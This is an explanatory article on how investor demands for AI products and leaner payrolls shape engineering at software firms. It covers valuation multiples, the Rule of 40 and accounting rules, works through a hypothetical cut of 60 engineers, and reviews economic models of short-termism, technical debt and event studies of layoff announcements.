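# How investor pressure for AI products and smaller workforces affects engineering at software firms

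## How software firms are valued and what engineering costs them

Investor pressure on a software firm is the influence that its shareholders, funds and lenders have over how it spends money and what it builds. In the mid-2020s, investors have demanded both products built around artificial intelligence (AI) and higher profit margins, which managers can reach quickly by employing fewer people. Both demands affect the engineering department, because engineers build the new products and account for a large part of the payroll. Critics expect the pressure to crowd out the testing, review and repair that keep software working. Defenders answer that many firms had hired more people than they needed, and that AI tools let a smaller team do the same work.

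### Payroll, profit and margin

Copying a program costs next to nothing, so a software firm spends little on materials and most of its money on the people who write, sell and support the product and the computers that run it. Even at Pure Storage, a data-storage company that also sells hardware, personnel costs, including salaries and pay in shares, are the largest part of every category of operating expense: research and development, sales and marketing, and administration.

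Outsiders can rarely put an exact figure on payroll because US companies report expenses by function, and the research and development line mixes salaries with software licences, computing and rent. Deloitte's *Frequently Asked Questions About ASU 2024-03 on Disaggregation of Income Statement Expenses* explains a new US rule that requires public companies to show employee pay separately within each expense line, for fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2026. Companies that report by calendar year will first do so in their annual reports for 2027. Until then, outsiders will usually estimate what a firm saves from staff cuts by multiplying a headcount by a guess at average pay.

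Operating profit is revenue minus the costs of running the business, before interest and tax. Operating margin is operating profit divided by revenue. In its *Financial Data*, the German business-software company SAP reports revenue of €36.8bn and operating expenses of €27.2bn for 2025, which leaves an operating profit of €9.6bn and a margin of 26%.

Gross margin is a narrower measure that deducts only the cost of delivering the product, such as servers and customer support, and not the cost of developing or selling it. SAP's cloud business had a gross margin of 74% in 2025. AI products have lower gross margins because every answer from a model uses computing that the firm must pay for. The makers of AI products surveyed in *2026 State of AI* (2026), by the investment firm ICONIQ, expected an average gross margin of about 52% for the year. So the two things investors want conflict. A firm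 that replaces a dollar of sales at a 74% margin with a dollar at 52% loses 22 cents of gross profit. To keep its operating margin, it must cut 22 cents from development, sales or administration, where most of the cost is pay. One large company and one survey of expectations are not enough to establish the size of the gap across the industry, but the computing cost of each answer explains why AI products have the lower margin.

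### Multiples, revenue per employee and the Rule of 40

A valuation multiple is a company's value divided by its yearly revenue or profit. Value usually means enterprise value, which is the market price of all the shares, plus debt, minus cash. Buyers tend to price mature, profitable firms on profit. They tend to use revenue for young or fast-growing firms, which may have no profit.

Even two revenue multiples can differ because they use different measures of revenue. Meritech (2026), a venture firm that tracks more than 100 public software companies, put the median in mid-August at 4.3 times annualised revenue (the latest quarter's revenue times four). In May, Activant's *Software is Dead?!* (2026) reported a median of 3.6 for an index of 77 companies, but it used the revenue analysts expected over the next twelve months, which is higher for a growing firm and so lowers the multiple. Both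 medians are well below earlier norms.

Revenue per employee is simpler but easier to misread. SAP's 110,650 employees brought in about €333,000 each in 2025. Lovable, whose product builds apps from written instructions, had 146 employees and more than $400m of annual recurring revenue (the yearly value of current subscriptions), or $2.74m each, according to *The Keys to AI-Native Software Company Hypergrowth* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). Such figures are outliers, though founders and investors cite them as proof of how small a team can be. Emergence's *Beyond Benchmarks 2026* (2026), which draws on the operating records of thousands of companies, found that non-AI companies still had more revenue per employee than AI companies in every segment. Some AI companies may have hired ahead of their sales. The ratio also leaves out what a firm pays for computing, so a company that replaces salaries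 with an equal bill for AI models looks more productive but makes no more profit.

Under the Rule of 40, a software firm's revenue growth and profit margin, in percentage points, should add up to at least 40. Feld (2015), a venture investor, heard the rule from a late-stage investor at a board meeting and published it for subscription software companies with at least $50m in revenue. A firm growing at 50% can run a loss equal to 10% of revenue, while one growing at 20% should have a profit margin of 20%. In AVC's *The 40% Rule* (2015), Fred Wilson, another investor at the same meeting, added that a firm with no growth needs a margin of 40% and one shrinking by 10% a year needs 50%.

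The rule has never had a fixed definition of profit. Feld preferred EBITDA, which is profit before interest, tax, and the gradual write-off of past investments. Wilson used operating margin. ServiceNow's *Annual Report 2024* uses free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, and says investors often measure business-software companies by the rule. Pay in shares lowers operating profit but uses no cash, so a firm that pays its engineers heavily in shares scores better on ServiceNow's version than on Wilson's.

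The Rule of 40 puts the most pressure on firms whose growth has slowed. According to Bain's *Hacking Software's Rule of 40*, young companies often meet the target through growth alone, while older ones have to raise their margins. In a later brief, *AI Brings Headwinds and Tailwinds to the Rule of 40*, Bain expects AI to make the target harder to hit, at least for a while.

Investors give growth more weight than margin, though the Rule of 40 counts them equally. Meritech fitted public companies' revenue multiples to their expected growth and cash margins, and found that one percentage point of growth was associated with the same increase in the multiple as 3.8 points of margin. Among companies with similar Rule of 40 scores, two faster-growing groups had median multiples of 12.0 and 14.7, while slower-growing groups with higher margins had medians of 4.5 and 4.8. Meritech expects slow-growing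 firms' multiples to stay low until growth returns, "likely through AI features". For managers of these firms, a new AI product therefore offers a larger reward than a payroll cut, but the product may not sell, while the saving from the cut is nearly certain.

### Who the investors are

Public shareholders see new results every quarter and can sell on any trading day, though index funds hold for years. Their formal power is to vote for directors, usually once a year. An activist fund can campaign for board seats or a sale of the company. Where founders hold shares with extra votes, as Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, other shareholders can do little except sell. Selling still lowers the value of the shares that managers and employees receive as pay.

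Venture funds buy minority stakes in young private companies. A fund typically runs for about ten years and earns its return when a company goes public or is sold, but the company faces an earlier deadline in its next funding round, which is often one or two years away. Venture investors commonly sit on the board and have a contractual right to veto a sale of the company or a new issue of shares. They have the most influence when they decide whether to invest more money.

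In a buyout, a private equity fund buys the whole company, usually with borrowed money and a plan to sell it within about three to seven years. The fund appoints the board, approves the budget and can replace the chief executive, so it can order staff cuts more directly than any other investor.

Lenders earn interest but get no share of any further gain, so they care mostly about what could go wrong before the loan falls due, often in five to seven years. They have no vote, but they can demand repayment or tougher terms if the borrower breaks the conditions in the loan contract, called covenants. PitchBook's *SaaS Is Dead, Long Live SaaS* (2026) advises private equity and credit investors to rewrite covenants with triggers for a gross margin below 60%. A borrower that moved all its sales to AI products with the 52% margin in ICONIQ's survey would set off that trigger. PitchBook instead advises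 venture funds to avoid companies that put a thin interface on someone else's model.

The mix of owners matters because different types of owners have very different powers. According to Mergers & Acquisitions' *The $1 Trillion Question Hanging Over Software* (2026), private equity and private credit (loans from funds instead of banks) have never been more concentrated in software.

### Three uses of "AI-native"

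"AI-native" broadly describes a product or company designed around AI models from the start, rather than one that added AI features or tools later. People use the term in three ways, and a company can be AI-native in one sense but not the others.

The term "AI-native" can describe what a company sells. Efrati's *‘AI Native’ Startups Pass $15 Billion in Annualized Revenue* applies it to companies that sell AI models or apps. High Alpha, which starts and funds software companies, uses a stricter definition in *Does It Pay to Be AI-Native?* and asks founders to rethink the whole product instead of adding features.

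"AI native" can also describe how a company works. *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (Reuters, 2026) reports a January 2026 plan for an "AI native" Meta, in which AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, would do much of the daily work under small groups of employees. The plan concerned staffing, so Meta, which sells advertising on social networks, could have carried it out without changing its products.

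Investors can also use AI as a label to sort companies. In November 2026 the venture firm Bessemer replaced its yearly Cloud 100 list of private companies with an AI 100. In *The Top Private AI-Native Companies Are Worth Over $3.5+ Trillion Combined*, Buchanan (2026) notes that the Cloud 100 of 2025 already included many AI companies, and that AI laboratories account for $1.97 trillion of the new list's $3.6 trillion. That total is therefore a poor guide to the typical company labeled AI. High Alpha reports that AI companies grow faster and have a higher median Rule of 40 score, which gives managers a reason to claim the label whatever their product or staffing.

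### One code change, from design to monitoring

Engineering rigour is the work that makes software dependable without adding features. Suppose an engineer at a payroll software firm has to change how the program calculates overtime. She first writes a short design that covers which other parts of the program use the overtime figure, what could go wrong and how to undo the change, and her colleagues comment on it. She then writes the code, by hand or with an AI tool. Another engineer reads it before it joins the shared program, a step called code review. Next, a server runs automated tests, often thousands, which check that known inputs still give the right results.

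In a staged release, the new version goes to perhaps 1% of customers, then 10%, then everyone, and engineers can reverse it at each stage. Monitoring tools track errors and response times, and alert an engineer at any hour if either rises too far. An incident is an unplanned failure that staff must respond to, and the change failure rate is the share of releases that cause a failure needing repair. Somebody also has to update the documentation, so that the next person to change the overtime code knows why it was written that way.

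Teams can do less at each of these steps by approving code after a glance, skipping tests or releasing to everyone at once, and customers will still see the same feature on the first day. AI tools strain these steps because they speed up writing code more than the work that follows. *AI code-testing startup Blacksmith hits $1 billion valuation as AI-written code surges* (Nolan, 2026) describes companies with more new code than their testing systems can handle. Blacksmith's valuation nearly doubled in two months, so investors evidently expect companies to spend heavily on testing. This is consistent with both overloaded checks and firms paying to expand them.

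Technical debt refers to shortcuts in code or design that save time now but make later changes slower or riskier. If our engineer copies the overtime formula into three places instead of writing it once, she saves a day. When the law changes, somebody has to update all three copies and may miss one. Such debt can be sensible. A startup that does not know whether anyone will buy its product has good reason to take the shortcut and rewrite the code later if the product survives.

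Quarterly accounts do not list code review or maintenance separately. Engineers' pay goes into research and development, whether they are reviewing code or building a new feature. Hosting bills and the pay of staff who keep the service running generally go into the cost of revenue. Skipped work is not recorded, and technical debt is not listed as a liability. The consequences reach the accounts only if something fails and leads to refunds or lost renewals. Even then, the accounts do not separate them from other causes of a bad quarter.

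Accounting rules also affect how soon engineering costs and job cuts show up in profit. Microsoft explains in *Management's Discussion and Analysis* that it records the cost of developing software for sale as an expense until the product is technologically feasible, a point generally reached shortly before release. Nearly all of an engineer's salary therefore reduces profit as the company pays it, and cutting the job raises profit just as quickly, apart from severance pay.

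Different US rules cover internal-use software, which includes many online services. A firm must capitalise some of the development costs, recording them as an asset and spreading the expense over later years. According to Deloitte, capitalisation currently starts once the preliminary stage of a project is complete. For fiscal years beginning after 15 December 2027, according to KPMG, it will start when management has committed the funding and completion is probable. The cost of adding new functions can qualify, but firms expense maintenance and bug fixes immediately. A firm that moves an engineer from repairs to a new feature can therefore report a higher operating profit this quarter while paying the same salary. Meritech's version of free cash flow subtracts capitalised software costs, so the move does not improve that figure.

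### An example firm

A hypothetical firm has yearly revenue of $200m, growing at 12%, and an operating profit of $20m. Its 300 engineers cost $200,000 each, or $60m in all, which is a third of its total costs. Management cuts 60 engineers, saving $12m a year, and spends $3m more on AI tools.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 300 | 240 |
| Revenue | $200m | $200m |
| Operating profit | $20m | $29m |
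| Operating margin | 10% | 14.5% |
| Rule of 40 score | 22 | 26.5 |
| Value at 15 times operating profit | $300m | $435m |

A 5% fall in costs raises profit by 45% because the firm started with a thin margin. At 15 times profit, a net saving of $9m a year adds $135m of value, or $2.25m for each job cut. Borrowing magnifies the percentage gain. If a private equity fund had paid $300m for the firm and borrowed half of that, its stake would rise from $150m to $285m.

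The firm's growth rate and profit margin still add up to far less than 40%. With growth at 12%, it would need a margin of 28%, which means $36m more profit than it had at the start. To save that much from engineering alone, it would have to cut 180 of its 300 engineers and spend nothing extra on AI.

The effect of the cut on the firm's value depends on how a buyer measures it. A buyer who paid Meritech's median of 4.3 times revenue would value the firm at $860m both before and after the cut. On Meritech's estimate that a point of growth is worth 3.8 points of cash margin, the extra 4.5 points of margin are worth about 1.2 points of growth, so a fall in growth from 12% to 10.8% would cancel them. Under the Rule of 40, growth would have to fall to 7.5% to cancel them. Meritech's estimate compares different companies at one moment and does not predict what happens to a single firm that cuts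 staff, but it shows how much the result depends on the assumption that growth holds. An AI bill of $12m ($50,000 for each remaining engineer) instead of $3m would also cancel the whole saving. The table leaves out any later cost of losing the 60 engineers.

For sums like these to make software less reliable, pressure has to pass along three links, and it can stop at any of them.

- Investors to managers. Investors have to reward AI products and smaller payrolls, or punish their absence, strongly enough that managers act differently from how they would have acted anyway. A firm that had hired too many people might cut 60 engineers with no investor in the room.
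- Managers to teams. The decision has to change daily engineering work, through fewer people, tighter deadlines or orders to use AI tools. Managers might instead drop a failing product and leave the other teams as they were.
- Teams to reliability. Engineers have to do less review, testing or repair than the software needs, and failures have to follow. If AI tools let 240 engineers check their work as well as 300 did, the firm keeps its $9m a year and its customers notice nothing.

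## Economic models of managers under investor pressure

Critics of investor pressure accuse managers of short-termism, which means giving up long-run value to raise results that investors can see soon. Economists have traditionally replied that share prices already take the long run into account, so a manager who harms the firm's future also lowers its share price today. Most of the models in this debate are older than AI coding tools, and those older models do not deal with software engineering. Any predictions about engineers drawn from them are therefore applications of the theory that the economists did not test.

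### Borrowing from next year's profit

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) showed that managers can damage a firm to impress investors even when the investors are rational and see through the attempt. In the model, a firm's underlying profit has a lasting part that drifts over the years and a temporary part that is noise, and investors see only the total. Managers can raise this year's profit by skipping work that would have raised next year's, which Stein treats as borrowing from next year's profit. The interest rate on the first dollar borrowed equals the return that shareholders require, and the rate rises with each further dollar because managers skip the least valuable work first, so the firm is worth most if they borrow nothing.

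The result depends on the assumptions that investors cannot observe the borrowing and that managers care about today's share price as well as future profit. In Stein's model, managers care about today's price because they sell a fraction of their shares each year, but a possible takeover or a need to issue new shares would have the same effect.

Suppose investors require a return of 10% a year and treat half of any surprise in profit as permanent. An unexpected dollar of profit this year then raises the firm's value by $5, because 50 cents a year forever is worth $5 at 10%. A manager who is about to sell shares gains from that rise.

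Investors know this, so they reduce reported profits by the amount they expect managers to have borrowed from future profits. This penalizes managers who don't borrow. If investors assume that every firm has skipped $3m of testing, a firm that pays for all of its testing looks $3m less profitable than it is. Stein compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma. It would be better if managers borrowed nothing and investors expected no borrowing, but if investors expected none, a manager would gain by borrowing.

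Managers in the model therefore demand too high a return before they pay for work that investors cannot see. This minimum return, the hurdle rate *h*, satisfies

1 + *h* = (1 + *r*) × (1 + *fa*/*r*) / (1 − *f*)

where *r* is the return shareholders require, *f* is the fraction of shares the manager sells each year, and *a* is the share of a profit surprise that investors treat as permanent. A manager who never sells has a hurdle rate of *r*, which is the right one for the firm. With *r* at 10%, *f* at 5% and *a* at one half, the hurdle rate is 45%. The manager would turn down repair work that returned 40% a year.

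The problem is smaller at start-ups, where investors can infer little about later years from this year's profit. If *a* falls to one tenth, the hurdle rate in the same example is 22%. Stein's model therefore predicts more pressure on upkeep at an established software company than at a young AI-native one.

Work is most at risk when investors cannot identify it in the accounts. Stein's examples are extra attention to clients and low prices meant to win market share. Code review and repair fit this description well because the accounts do not list them separately. A layoff fits less well because it is visible, although outsiders still cannot tell what the departed engineers did. Stein notes that other models cover visible acts like this. In those models, managers who know more than investors take costly actions to show that their firm is strong.

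He also gives one suggestive case of accounting affecting investment. Analog Devices, a chip maker, put more than $28m into young technology firms between 1980 and 1984, when its accounts left out those firms' yearly losses. A 1985 rule change brought the losses into its reported profit. Its yearly investment in such firms fell from $9.7m in 1984 to $4.5m in 1986, while its own research spending kept growing. Since this is only one company, the fall may have had other causes.

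### The later cost of the example cut

Suppose the example firm's cut of 60 engineers has a delayed cost. The firm still saves a net $9m a year, but from the third year onwards, failures and lost customers cost it $15m a year. At a discount rate of 10%, the two compare as follows:

- The saving is worth $9m / 0.10 = $90m today.
- The cost is worth $15m / 0.10 = $150m at the end of the second year, or $150m / 1.1² = about $124m today.

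The cut therefore destroys about $34m of value. Ignoring growth, operating profit rises from $20m to $29m for two years and then drops to $14m. An owner who sold the firm after two years at 15 times profit would receive $135m more than without the cut, provided the buyer did not foresee the later drop.

The cut breaks even if the later cost is about $10.9m a year. If the $15m cost is uncertain, the cut pays off on average as long as the probability of that cost is below about 73%. The cut also looks worthwhile to anyone who discounts the future at more than about 29% a year, including the manager with the 45% hurdle rate.

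The loss depends heavily on how long the failures last. If they stop after five years, their cost is worth about $47m today and the cut creates $43m of value. They would have to continue for about 14 years to cancel a permanent saving of $9m a year. A firm might keep losing customers for that long if nobody understands its code, but not if it can hire engineers to fix the problem.

### Growth or margins

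Managers in Stein's model have only one number to improve, but software investors look at both growth and margins. *Growth versus Margins* (Aghion and Stein, 2008) models a manager who divides a fixed amount of effort between raising sales and cutting costs. Investors use the results to judge the manager's ability, and they learn most from whichever measure the manager is working hardest to improve. If they believe a firm is pursuing growth, they give more weight to its sales, which rewards the manager for continuing to do so. Believing that the firm is cutting costs encourages further cost cutting in the same way.

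As its market nears saturation, a firm should gradually shift effort from growth to cutting costs. In the model, it waits too long because disappointing sales would hurt its share price, then switches abruptly and completely. Aghion and Stein cite Amazon, whose founder described focusing single-mindedly on growth for four years, then almost entirely on lowering costs for almost two.

Applied to software, the model implies that a firm can keep the engineers it hired during its growth phase for too long and then cut too many. Supporters and critics of layoffs could therefore both be right about the same company at different times. The model would treat a new AI product as a growth strategy, so it does not describe a firm that investors reward for launching one and cutting staff in the same year.

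### Measured output and unmeasured quality

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an employer who wants several things from a worker but can measure only some of them. The worker will do a certain amount of work for a fixed wage and is free to choose how to divide attention between the tasks. A bonus for measured results makes the worker try harder, but it also makes time spent on anything else less attractive. For example, paying factory workers by the piece can lead them to neglect quality or the care of their machines.

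In one model, a homeowner hires a building contractor and can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not the contractor's attention to detail. A job done with no attention to detail is worthless. The contractor finds an hour of either task equally tiring, so even a small bonus for finishing on time would lead the contractor to spend every hour on speed and none on detail. The best contract therefore has no such bonus, even if the contractor does not mind risk.

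In software, managers can easily count features shipped, code changes merged or uses of an AI tool. They find it much harder to measure whether a review was careful or a design will still work after the next change in the law. The model predicts that strong rewards for the work that is easy to count will draw effort away from the work that is hard to measure. A manager can reduce the damage by measuring quality better, as factories do when they inspect piecework closely.

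The prediction also depends on whether the tasks compete for effort. If doing more of one makes the other easier, rewarding the measured task can improve both. An engineer who has just written a feature understands it, so writing its tests is easier then than later. AI tools that produce useful tests along with the code would strengthen this effect. If they instead produce more code for the engineer to check, work on features leaves her less time for tests.

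Holmstrom and Milgrom sought to explain why so many employees receive fixed wages. The employer in their model knows not to reward output alone, so their theory does not by itself predict that firms will damage their software. Firms would do so only if the people setting targets overlooked the unmeasured work or expected to escape the consequences of neglecting it, as managers in Stein's model do by selling shares before the trouble starts.

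Another remedy is job design. Holmström and Milgrom find that employers should put easily measured tasks in one job, with strong rewards, and hard-to-measure tasks in another, with weak ones. A software firm could give feature teams delivery targets and pay a separate reliability team a flat salary. If the firm then cuts staff and merges the teams, the delivery targets can draw engineers away from reliability work, even if they have enough hours for both.

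### Automation and lost consumer demand

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) describes another way in which job cuts that make sense for one firm can leave everyone worse off, through lost consumer demand rather than software quality. Workers are also customers, so a firm that replaces them with AI reduces spending on the whole sector's products. The firm keeps all the savings on wages but bears only part of the lost sales. Its rivals bear the rest, which economists call a demand externality.

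The model has *N* identical firms. Automating a task saves *s*, the worker's wage minus the cost of the AI, and removes *ℓ* of consumer spending from the sector. Each further task is harder to automate, with the difficulty rising at a rate *k*. A firm acting alone automates a fraction (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k* of its tasks, while the fraction that maximises the firms' combined profit is (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*.

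One of the paper's numerical examples has seven firms. AI costs 30% of a wage, so each automated task saves 70% of a wage. Displaced workers recover 30% of their lost income, and workers spend half their income on the sector's products. Each automated task therefore reduces the sector's sales by 35% of a wage, but the firm that automates it loses sales worth only 5% of a wage. With *k* equal to one wage, every firm automates 65% of its tasks, which raises its profit by less than 2% of its original wage bill compared with no automation. If all the firms stopped at 35%, each firm's profit would rise by about 6% of that wage bill.

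Their main propositions follow from this gap between what a firm saves and what the sector loses.

- The gap grows with the number of competitors and disappears for a monopolist, which bears all of the lost sales itself.
- Foresight does not help, because each firm does best by automating whatever its rivals do. An agreement to hold back would collapse for the same reason.
- Both workers and owners lose, so the result is waste and not a transfer from one group to the other.
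- More productive AI widens the gap. Each firm expects to take market share by automating faster than its rivals, but the gains cancel when all of them do it.
- Falling wages, new competitors and profit-sharing with workers do not remove the gap under ordinary conditions. A universal basic income or a tax on profits leaves the decision to automate unchanged.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas propose a tax on each automated task equal to the loss it imposes on rivals, *ℓ*(1 − 1/*N*). In the example, the tax is 30% of a wage, which cuts automation from 65% to 35%. The government could spend the revenue on retraining, which would reduce the lost demand and so the tax needed later. If displaced workers moved to better-paid jobs, automation would benefit rivals, and firms would automate too little.

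The basic model assumes that AI and a worker produce the same output from each task, so it cannot predict whether software becomes less reliable. Its demand effect is likely to be weak for a firm that sells payroll software to businesses, since the engineers it laid off were never its customers. The model's main relevance to engineering is that a manager who expects mass layoffs to hurt the whole industry still has a reason to make them. The model covers one sector and one period, and the paper presents it as a warning about a weakness in the economy, not as evidence of a current crisis.

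### Investors as a check on overstaffing

Investor pressure looks more useful if managers waste money when left alone. In *Agency Costs of Free Cash Flow, Corporate Finance, and Takeovers*, Jensen (1986) argued that managers tend to make firms larger than they should be, because size brings power and higher pay. Firms that reward middle managers with promotions also need to keep growing to create those positions. The temptation to overexpand is greatest when a firm has free cash flow, which Jensen defines as the cash left after it has funded every project worth more than it costs.

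Jensen's main example is the oil industry after the 1970s. Oil companies had plenty of cash and too much capacity, yet they kept spending on exploration. Estimates of the value of what they found range from less than 60 cents to 90 cents for each dollar spent. Managers resisted cutting back because it threatened the careers of the people involved, and often only a takeover bid forced the change. Large corporate debts can also force managers to find savings, because a firm can reduce its dividend but risks bankruptcy if it misses interest payments.

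Like Jensen's oil companies, a software firm with loyal subscribers and slowing growth earns steady cash and may have few good new projects. If the example firm's 60 engineers were building features that nobody wanted, cutting their jobs has no later cost and is worth the full $90m. A manager might never have made the cut without an investor's demand, since dismissing colleagues is unpleasant and shrinks the department.

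The argument assumes that the firm has more staff than useful work and that pressure removes only the waste. Jensen himself expected debt to matter less as a check on managers at fast-growing firms with profitable projects and no spare cash. Stein doubted that outsiders could target waste so precisely. He pointed out that firms reduce both costs and investment after debt-financed buyouts, which could mean they are cutting waste or cutting good projects that the accounts record as running costs. Either theory could therefore explain higher margins in the first years after a cut.

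### Share prices that look ahead

Investors who plan to sell next month can still care about profits ten years away, because the next buyer will pay for them. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that a trader can gain from a factory modernisation without holding the shares until it pays off, since the price rises as soon as the market expects the benefit. Short holding periods alone therefore do not make a market short-sighted. If investors could foresee the example firm's $15m yearly cost, the firm's value would fall by $34m when it announced the cut, and a manager who owned shares would have a good reason not to make the cut.

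This argument depends on investors knowing roughly what the departing engineers' work was worth, and on share prices reflecting that knowledge more than noise. Stein also assumes an efficient market, so he disagrees with the optimists about what investors can observe, not about whether they are rational. The two sides also differ on how to pay managers. Jensen blamed short-sighted management partly on managers owning too little stock. In Stein's model, the amount of stock managers own doesn't affect the hurdle rate, but barring them from selling it for many years does.

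Share-price reactions are harder to interpret as a result. Prices often rise when firms announce new investment, and Jensen took this as a sign that managers have no reason to hold back on investment. Stein replied that if managers require too high an expected return before approving a project, each announcement is especially good news, so the price should rise even though the firm invests too little.

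### The value of moving early

A firm can get an AI product out early by taking shortcuts in the code. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari (2026), in *Strategic Technical Debt*, compare such a shortcut to a call option, which gives its holder the right to buy something later at a fixed price. The firm pays little for a rough version now and pays for repairs only if the product succeeds. The shortcut is the better choice when

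saving now > *δ* × [*pD* + (1 − *p*)*S*]

where *p* is the chance of success, *D* is the cost of repair, and *δ* converts later costs into today's money. *S* is the extra value that the firm could have reused from a solid version if the product had failed.

Suppose a rough version costs $2m, a solid one costs $5m, and repairing the rough one later would cost another $5m. With a 30% chance of success, *δ* at 0.9 and nothing to reuse, the expected cost of repair is about $1.4m today, well below the $3m the rough version saves. But if the solid version would leave $4m more in reusable parts after a failure, the expected cost of the shortcut rises to about $3.9m, and the firm should build the solid version from the start. Shortcuts also accumulate. In a calculation with invented parameters, more technical debt raised the confidence a firm needed before it expanded a product, from 57% to 88%.

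The option argument applies only when the firm can abandon the product and the shortcuts will need fixing only if the product succeeds. It does not justify leaving a security hole unpatched or a customer database without backups, since either can do harm whether or not the product succeeds. It also does not apply to an established payroll system, because the firm will almost certainly keep the system and have to fix nearly all the shortcuts.

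Moving early also makes sense only if rivals cannot easily take back what a firm gains. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari leave competition out of their model, but note that a race with rivals reduces the value of waiting and could justify more debt than their rule allows. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's result about market share weakens the case for moving early, because when every firm seeks the same advantage at once, none may gain it. Layoffs also differ from product launches, because a firm that waits a year to see how well AI tools perform can still cut 60 engineers then, while one that cuts now may be unable to recover their knowledge.

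### Letting better AI repay the debt

Technical debt normally costs more to repay as more code depends on the original shortcut. *Negative-interest tech debt* (Duffield, 2026) argues that AI could reverse this. If next year's models are much better at repairing code, a bad design may be cheaper to fix then than now, even after engineers have built on top of it. *This is a Time of Technical Deflation* (Shapiro, 2026) argues similarly that firms repay technical debt with labour, which is getting cheaper. *Stop worrying about technical debt* (Graham) adds that developers get more credit for features than for cleaning up code, while an AI agent can do the tedious cleanup in the background.

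Delaying repairs saves money only if AI lowers the price of each repair enough to offset the growth in repairs needed. If the amount of repair needed grows by 50% a year as new code piles up, and AI lowers the price of each unit of repair by 40% a year, the total cost falls by 10% a year, since 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. If AI lowers the price by only 20%, the total rises by 20% a year. Duffield calls relying on the faster fall in price a gamble, because nobody knows how quickly AI will improve. The blogger One Happy Fellow expects firms to use each new model to write even more code, until progress levels off and they are left with programs that neither people nor tools can understand.

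AI has progressed quickly in 2026, and engineers have used it to rewrite some very large programs in days or months, so the premise is plausible for at least part of the work. It is less plausible for technical debt that involves decisions about the whole system. *What Should a Software Team Spend on Agents?* (2026), a simulation study, assumes that AI agents can repair ordinary code by themselves but that people must still review changes to the architecture, the way the main parts fit together. In its model, faster development adds to both code debt and architectural debt. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (2026) similarly suggests that AI may improve the code while the team loses track of how it works and why people wanted it that way.

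An AI tool can also encourage technical debt, as a case in *When Code Gets Cheap, Evaluation Gets Scarce* (2026) shows. A developer building grading software proposed a single shared model of the scoring rules. The AI assistant advised against it as over-engineering, and the project ended up with copies of the logic in many places, each of which needed attention whenever the rules changed. One project is weak evidence of how often this happens, and a newer model might give better advice.

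Even if AI makes repairs cheap, firms should not necessarily take more shortcuts. Azarang and Azarang Esfandiari point out that cheap code also narrows the cost difference between a rough version and a solid one, so a shortcut saves less. The extra features that shortcuts make possible may also be worth less. Duke, who runs the newsletter company Buttondown, argues in *Tech debt is weird* (2026) that a feature brings less advantage once it costs little to build, presumably because competitors can build it too.

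Customers may leave while a firm waits for better models, and later repairs will not necessarily bring them back. The result for the example firm depends heavily on how the $15m yearly cost changes after it first appears. If better AI reduced that cost by about 4% a year, the cut would roughly break even. If the cost instead grew by 3% a year as debt accumulated, the loss from the cut would rise from $34m to about $87m.

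## What share prices and company sales reward

Managers in Stein's model skip useful work because investors pay more for a firm that reports a higher profit today. To check whether investors pay more for firms that offer AI products or cut jobs, researchers can measure how share prices move after an announcement and compare the prices investors pay for different kinds of software company.

### How an event study works

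An event study estimates how much a piece of news changed a firm's share price. The researcher starts by identifying the event date, which is the first trading day when investors could react. If a firm announces layoffs after the market closes on Thursday, the event date is Friday.

Next comes the expected return, meaning what the share would probably have done without the news. The method in *Quantitative Methods in Finance* (2026) compares the firm's daily returns with the market's over about a year, ending two days before the event. A regression on those figures gives *β*, which measures how strongly the share moves with the market, and *α*, its average daily drift apart from the market. The abnormal return on the event date is then

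abnormal return = actual return − (*α* + *β* × market return)

Suppose a software firm has a *β* of 1.2 and an *α* of zero. On the day it announces layoffs, the market rises by 1% and its shares rise by 4%. The expected return is 1.2%, so the abnormal return is 2.8%. Researchers often add up the abnormal returns over several days, such as from the day before the event to the day after, to include price changes from leaks and slow reactions. They call the total a cumulative abnormal return.

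One firm's result is weak evidence, because shares move every day for reasons nobody can identify. If this firm's abnormal return typically varies by 2.5 percentage points on an ordinary day, a move of 2.8 points is unremarkable. Averaging over 100 unrelated announcements reduces that variation to about a quarter of a point.

Averaging does not remove the effect of other news that tends to arrive with the event. Many firms announce layoffs in their quarterly results, and if profits beat forecasts on the same day, the calculation counts a rise caused by the profits as a reaction to the layoff. A researcher can drop such cases, but may then lose many of the largest layoffs. News about the whole software industry causes a similar problem. If all software shares fall, one firm's fall looks like a reaction to its announcement unless the researcher compares it with an index of software shares instead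 of a general market index, which also includes banks and oil companies.

Investors also react only to what they did not already expect. If they put the chance of a layoff at 80% and think it would add 5% to the firm's value, they have already raised the price by 4%, and the announcement adds only about 1% more. The announcement can also reveal weak sales or, in the signal models mentioned earlier, managers' confidence. An event study measures the combined reaction, which reflects investors' opinion at the time, and that opinion may turn out to be wrong.

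### Reactions to AI investments and layoffs

Mark Ma, who teaches business at the University of Pittsburgh, and his colleagues collected hundreds of announcements of AI investments and layoffs that US public companies made over five years, along with thousands of company financial reports and millions of employee reviews. Ma explains in Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) that announcements of job cuts caused by AI became more frequent along with announcements of AI investment. Some companies laid people off before spending heavily on AI, to free up money for it.

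The average share-price reaction to the layoffs was close to zero. More than half of the reactions were negative or close to zero, while a few companies' shares jumped. Ma reports that announcements of AI investment do not consistently raise share prices either.

Ma reads the weak share-price response to layoffs as a sign that the cuts carry large hidden costs. But the average response could also be near zero because investors expected many of the cuts, or because the savings were too small to detect. If a company worth $100bn saves $20m a year, its value rises by about $200m at a discount rate of 10%, or 0.2%. Even an average over several hundred announcements might not distinguish a gain that small from noise.

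Investors may also not know whether a cut will help. The example firm's cut of 60 engineers breaks even if the chance of the later $15m yearly cost is about 73%. Investors who estimated that chance would leave the share price unchanged, even though the cut would eventually prove either very good or very bad for the firm. An average share-price reaction near zero is therefore poor evidence about whether layoffs do harm.

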